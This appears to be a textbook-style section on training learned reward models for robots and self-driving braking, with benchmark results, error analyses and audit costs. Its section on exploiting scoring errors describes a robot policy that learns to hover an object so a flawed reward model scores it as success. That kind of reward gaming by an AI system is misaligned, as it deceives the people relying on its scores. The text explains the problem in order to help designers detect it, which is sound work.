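| Correction | Constant attention from a skilled operator | An action for every corrected step | Robot gets credit for the operator's success | Short manipulation tasks that a person can do by remote control |

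## Letting a trained model do the scoring

A person rating 30-second clips gets through about 100 an hour. A controller in training can produce far more, and its behaviour keeps changing, so old ratings may not cover what it does next. A reward model does the repetitive part of this work by predicting the scores a person would give.

### From scored episodes to a reward

The usual procedure has five steps:

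1. Collect recordings of a task, each with its instruction and a score.
2. Add failures, because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations.
3. Train a model to predict the score from the video and the instruction.
4. Compare its predictions with human scores on tasks it did not train on.
5. Stop updating the model and use its output as the reward.

The model's score can take several forms. A success classifier, like the one in HIL-SERL, outputs yes or no, which gives a sparse reward. An end-of-episode progress score also gives one number per attempt, but it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. A per-step progress estimate gives a dense reward, but there are many more chances for error.

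Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, compared these forms in simulation. They trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, to predict the simulator's scores for whole episodes. They then used its predictions to improve policies for three manipulation tasks. Policies trained on the model's progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, but policies trained on the model's yes-or-no verdicts did clearly worse.

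The true signal was also yes or no, so the format alone can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is that a wrong yes-or-no answer reverses the whole reward, whereas giving a 4 instead of a 5 changes it only slightly. A five-level score worked about as well as a continuous one, and Lee and colleagues chose the five-level score because people can apply it more consistently.

### Turning successes into failures

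Most of *RoboReward*'s videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million successful robot demonstrations. A model trained only on these could give every one of them a 5 and never be wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore created examples of failure from the successful demonstrations in two ways.

One was to change the instruction and keep the video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows full success if the instruction is "place the pepper in the pot", partial progress if it is to put the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it is to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI, described each video and planned instructions for which the video would score from 1 to 4. A smaller language model wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked them.

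The other was to cut the video short and keep the instruction, so that the robot stops before it has finished. GPT-5 mini checked these scores too, using the following rubric:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that helps with the task |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet |
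| 5 | Every requirement met |

Like the success labels in an earlier section, the rubric covers only the final state, so a careless attempt can still get a 5.

The finished training set has 45,072 episode-score pairs. Of these, 7,337 come from RoboArena, a project where people scored real attempts by robot policies, including natural failures.

The manufactured failures made the predicted scores much more accurate. Lee and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and correct scores on the five-point scale. Their smaller model had an error of 0.845 after training on everything, 1.075 without the shortened clips, and 1.450 without either kind of manufactured failure. The same model had an error of 1.032 before any of this training, so training it almost entirely on successful demonstrations and RoboArena made it worse. All three trained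 versions had an error of about 0.8 on RoboArena's own episodes, so a designer who tested on only that robot would have missed the problem.

### The ranking of 22 models

Lee and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested these and 20 other models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that did not appear in the training set. These are some of the results:

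| Model | Error, all episodes | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

If the five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models had a larger error than that.

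GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates how well it scores. It had filtered the manufactured examples, so the test set included only those it had already accepted. A person then checked every test example, but saw GPT-5 mini's explanation while deciding, and *RoboReward* discarded the examples that the person rejected. On RoboArena, where the scores originally came from people, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B did without the extra training.

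The ranking includes no models released after December 2025, so a newer general model may have overtaken RoboReward 8B. Newer models don't always score better, though. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a lower error than both GPT-5.1 from November (0.901) and GPT-5.2 from December (0.887). The benchmark is public, so a designer can test a newer model on it before choosing.

The average also hides large differences between robots. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot handling towels, which supplied only 161 of its training pairs. On a set of kitchen tasks from Stanford, its error was 0.890, compared with 0.495 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.283 on one robot's recordings to 1.366 on another's. A designer therefore needs the error for their own robot, camera position and task, which the overall ranking does not give.

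### Training a real robot on the scores

In the simulated tasks, reward models with smaller errors on held-out episodes generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues then tested their 8B model on a real robot arm. They started from a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it with one score at the end of each attempt. The table gives the success rates over 20 trials per task:

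| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gap between 50% and 75% is only five successes in 20 trials, so it could be chance. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini is more convincing because it is larger and appears on both tasks. The trials measure only the trained policies, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

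The reward model saved little human labour in this experiment. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so there were at least 86 attempts. At five seconds each, a person could judge 86 attempts in about seven minutes, and someone usually has to watch a robot in training anyway. A reward model is more useful when many robots are learning many tasks, or when there are thousands of attempts.

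Lee and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google DeepMind trained on robotics data. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed shut, and 2 to one in which the robot pulled the drawer open. It also gave a 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. When they asked it to describe the video of the shut drawer, it included a firm grip on the handle and a pull, neither of which the video clearly showed. It identified the objects correctly but got the outcome wrong, and the reward depends on the outcome.

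### Scoring every step

TOPReward, the method of Chen and colleagues, gets a progress estimate from a general model without training it. A program shows the model the video up to time t and a statement that the robot completes the task. It then reads off the probability of "True" as the model's next word. The reward is

r = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction)

If this probability rises from 1% to 50% to 90%, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7 to −0.1. Chen and colleagues chose this method because open models are unreliable when asked to write a percentage.

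On 497 successful recordings, the estimates from Qwen3-VL 8B had a rank correlation of 0.94 with time. The same model reached only 0.32 when prompted to write progress numbers for shuffled frames. But the method's performance depends heavily on the model. A larger Qwen3-VL scored 0.86, and another open model, Molmo2, scored 0.62. On a different set of recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with this method (0.43) than when it wrote the numbers itself (0.57), possibly because its interface forces every request into a chat format.

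A score that tracked only elapsed time would get 1 on this measure, because it would rise throughout a successful recording. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether the model's score also depended on the instruction, and found that it did. They then used the scores to give some parts of human demonstrations more weight in imitation learning. On one difficult task, the resulting policy succeeded in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 7 of 10 for ordinary imitation learning.

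Training labels can also come from a frame's position in the recording. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording and labelled them 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They used these labels to train separate models for progress, task completion and comparisons between two moments. Nobody had to score the frames, but the labelled progress rises even during a pause. In one of Krack and colleagues' recordings, an expert policy moves the robot away from a drawer before closing it, so a reward model trained on frame order would encourage that detour.

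Wu and colleagues report an average progress error of 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.378 before training. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven levels, a program that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.27. The model can still be useful, because the time labels are a poor measure of progress. When Wu and colleagues used the simulator's own signals instead, the model ordered 80% of pairs correctly for the original policy and 93% for the improved one.

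Krack and colleagues avoid time labels by learning from reward functions that engineers had already written for a simulator. Their Rewarding DINO model takes two camera images and an instruction as input, and learns which of two states has the higher reward. It is small enough to run at every step. When they added its output to a simulated success signal as potential-based shaping, policies learned most of the eight test tasks from scratch, including several that policies trained on the success signal alone did not learn. But the reward model had been trained on all eight tasks, and it was much less accurate on recordings of random behaviour, which is what an untrained policy produces.

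Robometer, which Anthony Liang and colleagues published in 2026, learns from comparisons between attempts. Krack and colleagues explain that one part of it learns to prefer expert demonstrations to failed or mediocre attempts, so Robometer can train on failures without a progress label for every frame.

### A direct comparison

Wu and colleagues used four of these reward models to improve the same simulated policy, with a new score every ten steps:

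| Reward used for further training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

These results are weak evidence for a ranking. Wu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, trained one policy per reward, and found that a policy's success rate typically varied by one to three points between evaluations. Even the simulator's own reward added only five points, so the models had little room to differ. RoboReward was built to judge finished episodes but here had to score unfinished ones. The table does suggest that a reward model with good published results can leave a policy worse than before training.

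Their real-robot tests support the same conclusion. The team collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them, and trained the policy to imitate the better ones. For opening a drawer, success rose from 47% to 62% with the specialised model's scores, but fell to 18% with scores from Qwen3-VL without extra training. For pulling a tissue from a box, success rose from 8% to 88% with the specialised model's scores and to 95% with Qwen3-VL's. Each figure comes from 60 trials.

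How the designer uses a progress estimate matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose each step's reward is the progress so far, and success ends the episode. A robot that is 90% finished with 50 steps left can collect 45 points by waiting, but only 1 by finishing at once. Rewarding the change in progress, or using progress as a potential for reward shaping, removes the incentive to wait.

Computing time can also be a limit. A progress query took Wu and colleagues about 0.36 seconds, so one model would need 36 minutes to score all 6,000 steps of our drive. Their comparison model writes out its reasoning and takes about seven seconds per query, so it would need nearly 12 hours, longer than a person would take at five seconds per score.

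### Mistakes and recovery

Reward models trained on successful demonstrations get few examples of progress going backwards. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues) addresses this with ReSTEP, an October 2026 benchmark of 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Labels mark each stage of the task and every frame in which something is going wrong. Mistakes occur in 263 recordings, but all 263 end in success, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model recognises an attempt that never recovers.

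The target progress falls during a mistake, but no faster than it was rising before. If it was rising by 0.2 percentage points per frame, a 30-frame mistake lowers it by up to 6 points. Dropping a bottle therefore lowers the target by the same amount as a harmless empty grasp of the same length, and a designer who wants to penalise breakages more heavily would have to change the targets.

REMORA, the model that Wang and colleagues trained on these targets, keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. It then chooses the likely level closest to its previous estimate rather than averaging the levels. If an image could come from a stage that is either 20% or 70% complete, the average, 45%, would match neither. On the bottle task, REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 when it used the median of the same probabilities.

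An earlier model, SARM, had an error of 3.5 points on the bottle task. It ordered the moments of a recording slightly better than REMORA, but its estimates were much less smooth. On the parcel task, REMORA's error was 1.1 points and SARM's was 1.8, but only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake, compared with 25 in the bottle test. Wang and colleagues have not yet used the estimates to train a policy, and their method needs stage and error marks for every new task.

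### Labelling recorded drives

Driving companies have large stores of recordings without rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025) labels such recordings automatically, so that a policy can learn from them without driving. The study covers cars approaching a zebra crossing where a parked vehicle may hide a pedestrian.

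A trained network assigns each pixel of the camera image to one of 28 classes, such as road, pedestrian or zebra crossing. A set of rules then looks for a pedestrian on the road, a crossing that vehicles partly hide, and a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. If the combined risk is high enough, the program marks the scene as dangerous. With v for the car's speed and d for its distance from the pedestrian, the main part of the reward is

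−ζv² / (d + ε) in a dangerous scene, and +μv in a safe one

where ζ and μ are weights and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. There is also a penalty for hitting the pedestrian and one for abrupt changes of speed. If the program misses a pedestrian, the car earns a reward for driving faster towards them.

Asodia and colleagues tested the danger labels on 1,315 images from real drives recorded by Audi. One person had marked 318 of them as dangerous. The program agreed on only 28.9% of those, or about 92 images, and marked 235 of the other 997 as dangerous too. It therefore flagged 29% of the images that the person considered dangerous and 24% of those the person considered safe. These counts give a kappa of about 0.05, barely above chance. (The paper also gives a total of 341 flagged images, but its other counts add up to about 327.)

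The two sets of rewards nevertheless had similar distributions, because both came from the same formula and about a quarter of the images counted as dangerous in each. A designer who compared only the distributions would have missed the disagreement.

The person made some of the errors. In one image, the person overlooked a pedestrian almost hidden behind a road sign, but the program detected the pedestrian. In another, the program missed a pedestrian in plain view, perhaps because the pixels below the pedestrian were partly road markings. With one annotator, we can't tell whether the person or the program was right more often, and Asodia and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

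Asodia and colleagues also trained policies on 22,101 simulated frames, using labels from their own program and from a small vision-language model. The program labelled the frames in half an hour. The model took about 60 hours, or ten seconds per frame, twice the five seconds a person would need. In the hardest test, with heavy pedestrian traffic and the crossing fully hidden, one learning algorithm succeeded on 91% of drives with the program's labels and 77% with the model's. With another algorithm, the policies collided on 40% of drives when trained on the model's labels and 9% when trained on the program's. The researchers recommend using vision-language models to judge or compare whole trajectories instead of scoring single frames.

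Good driving results can also hide bad labels. The first algorithm still succeeded on 89% of drives when half the episodes had a reward of zero at every step and the rest had the simulator's rewards. A designer should therefore check the labels directly as well as test the policy.

### Visual shortcuts

A reward model can score well by relying on something in the image that merely accompanies success, which is a form of overfitting. For example, if the robot in every successful recording returns its arm to a resting position after putting a cup on a shelf, the model could learn that a resting arm means success. It would then give the maximum score to a robot that never moves.

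Manufactured failures protect against some of these shortcuts. When the same video appears with several instructions and different scores, the model has to use the instruction. Shortened clips help less because they usually end with the arm still moving, which could teach the model to treat a resting arm as an even stronger sign of success. Ruling out this shortcut requires real failures in which the arm also returns to rest.

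A designer can check whether the scoring model relies on shortcuts by recording attempts that differ only in outcome, such as one that ends with the cup on the shelf and one that ends with it still on the table. These should get different scores, while changing the background or camera angle should leave the score almost unchanged.

Results on a new task are harder to interpret. Rewarding DINO ordered 93% of pairs correctly on its training tasks but only 51% on closing a drawer, although the model had learned to score opening one. Krack and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test task's reward, which is nearly always zero during random behaviour and so gives the pairs no meaningful order. The model did much better on expert attempts at the same task.

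### When the policy exploits scoring errors

A reward model's average error can be small while one of its mistakes is very valuable to the policy. Take the robot that held the toy monkey above the towel and received a 5. Suppose it can hover there in 95% of attempts, and the reward model mistakes this for success 60% of the time. Putting the monkey down properly works in 50% of attempts, and the model recognises 90% of those. It correctly rejects everything else. The chances of a high score are then

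hovering: 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%

placing: 0.50 × 0.90 = 45%

A policy trained on these scores will learn to hover. If one test video in 100 shows hovering, the mistake adds only 0.6 percentage points to the model's error rate on the test set. Once the policy hovers in nearly every attempt, the same model is wrong more than half the time, because training has moved the policy towards the cases the model gets wrong.

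The "delusions" that Cabi and colleagues had to correct were mistakes of this kind. A designer should therefore look first at recent attempts with high scores, because that is where harmful mistakes are most likely to be. It also helps to have a person or a separate sensor evaluate the policy, since a policy that has learned to exploit a reward model will get high scores from it.

Using the model only for potential-based shaping limits the damage, provided a reliable check decides whether the task succeeded. Such shaping is normally guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but Krack and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not fully apply when the model works from camera images, because different states can look the same.

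### How many human labels remain

The systems in this section need very different amounts of human work:

| System | Human work behind the scores |
|---|---|
| RoboReward | Demonstrations, 7,337 scored attempts for training, and a check of each of the 2,831 test examples |
| TOPReward | None for training; subtask times for the test recordings |
| Large Reward Models | Demonstrations and other recordings, without manual scores |
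| Rewarding DINO | Reward functions that engineers wrote for the simulated tasks |
| REMORA | Stage and error marks for recordings of each task |

A model that needs no training labels still needs an audit on the designer's own robot. If a person checks n randomly chosen attempts that the model scored as successes and finds no mistakes, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of such scores are wrong. For 300 attempts, that limit is 1%. If each clip lasts ten seconds and each verdict takes another five, the audit takes 75 minutes and costs 25 dollars at the usual wage. Getting the same assurance for each of 14 types of robot requires 4,200 attempts and 17.5 hours.

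The designer should also check some of the recorded failures. Suppose the model marks 80% of attempts as successes, and the audit shows that 10% of those recorded successes were failures and 5% of the recorded failures were successes. The true success rate is then about 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 73%.

An audit applies only to the kind of behaviour it sampled, so the designer has to repeat it when the policy changes substantially. Repeating it removes much of the saving in small training runs. If each round produces 600 attempts, checking 300 of them takes half as long as having a person score them all. If each round produces 60,000, the same audit covers 0.5% of them, and the model replaces about 250 hours of human scoring.
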